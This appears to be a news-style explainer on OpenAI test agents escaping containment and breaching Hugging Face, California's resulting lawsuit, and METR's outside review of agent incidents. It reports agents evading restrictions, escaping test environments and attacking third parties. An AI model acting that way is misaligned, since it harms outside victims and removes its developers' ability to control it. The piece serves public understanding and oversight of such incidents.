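Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI had already seen an internal model look for ways around restrictions and had built safeguards in response, but this did not stop the agents in its tests.

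A developer can therefore harm strangers with a model it has never sold. Testing may be riskier than ordinary use in some ways, since in this case OpenAI had told the agents to hack something. Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing would protect the public from a bad product but not from this sort of accident. The record so far suggests that even careful developers have trouble avoiding such accidents. Anthropic has reported similar escapes, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. A long record of equally strong models staying inside their test environments would be evidence that careful developers can avoid them.

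California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these were OpenAI's own reports to the state, not confirmed attacks. California wants court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000, so the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The company says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegations remain untested.

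### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders can't judge the danger of internal use unless companies give them access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' reasoning. It also reviewed unpublished evidence about whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and could decide what unpublished evidence of its own METR could reveal.

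After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, work on its premises for six days. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. There was so much material that they had to have AI agents read much of it, and those agents were often unreliable. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

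OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free API use for the work. It admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again, a concern for any investigator who depends on invitations, and that this affected some drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions.

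METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. At OpenAI, the researchers arrived after a victim had detected the attack. The case for outside access would be stronger if an evaluator found a serious incident that neither the developer nor a victim had noticed.
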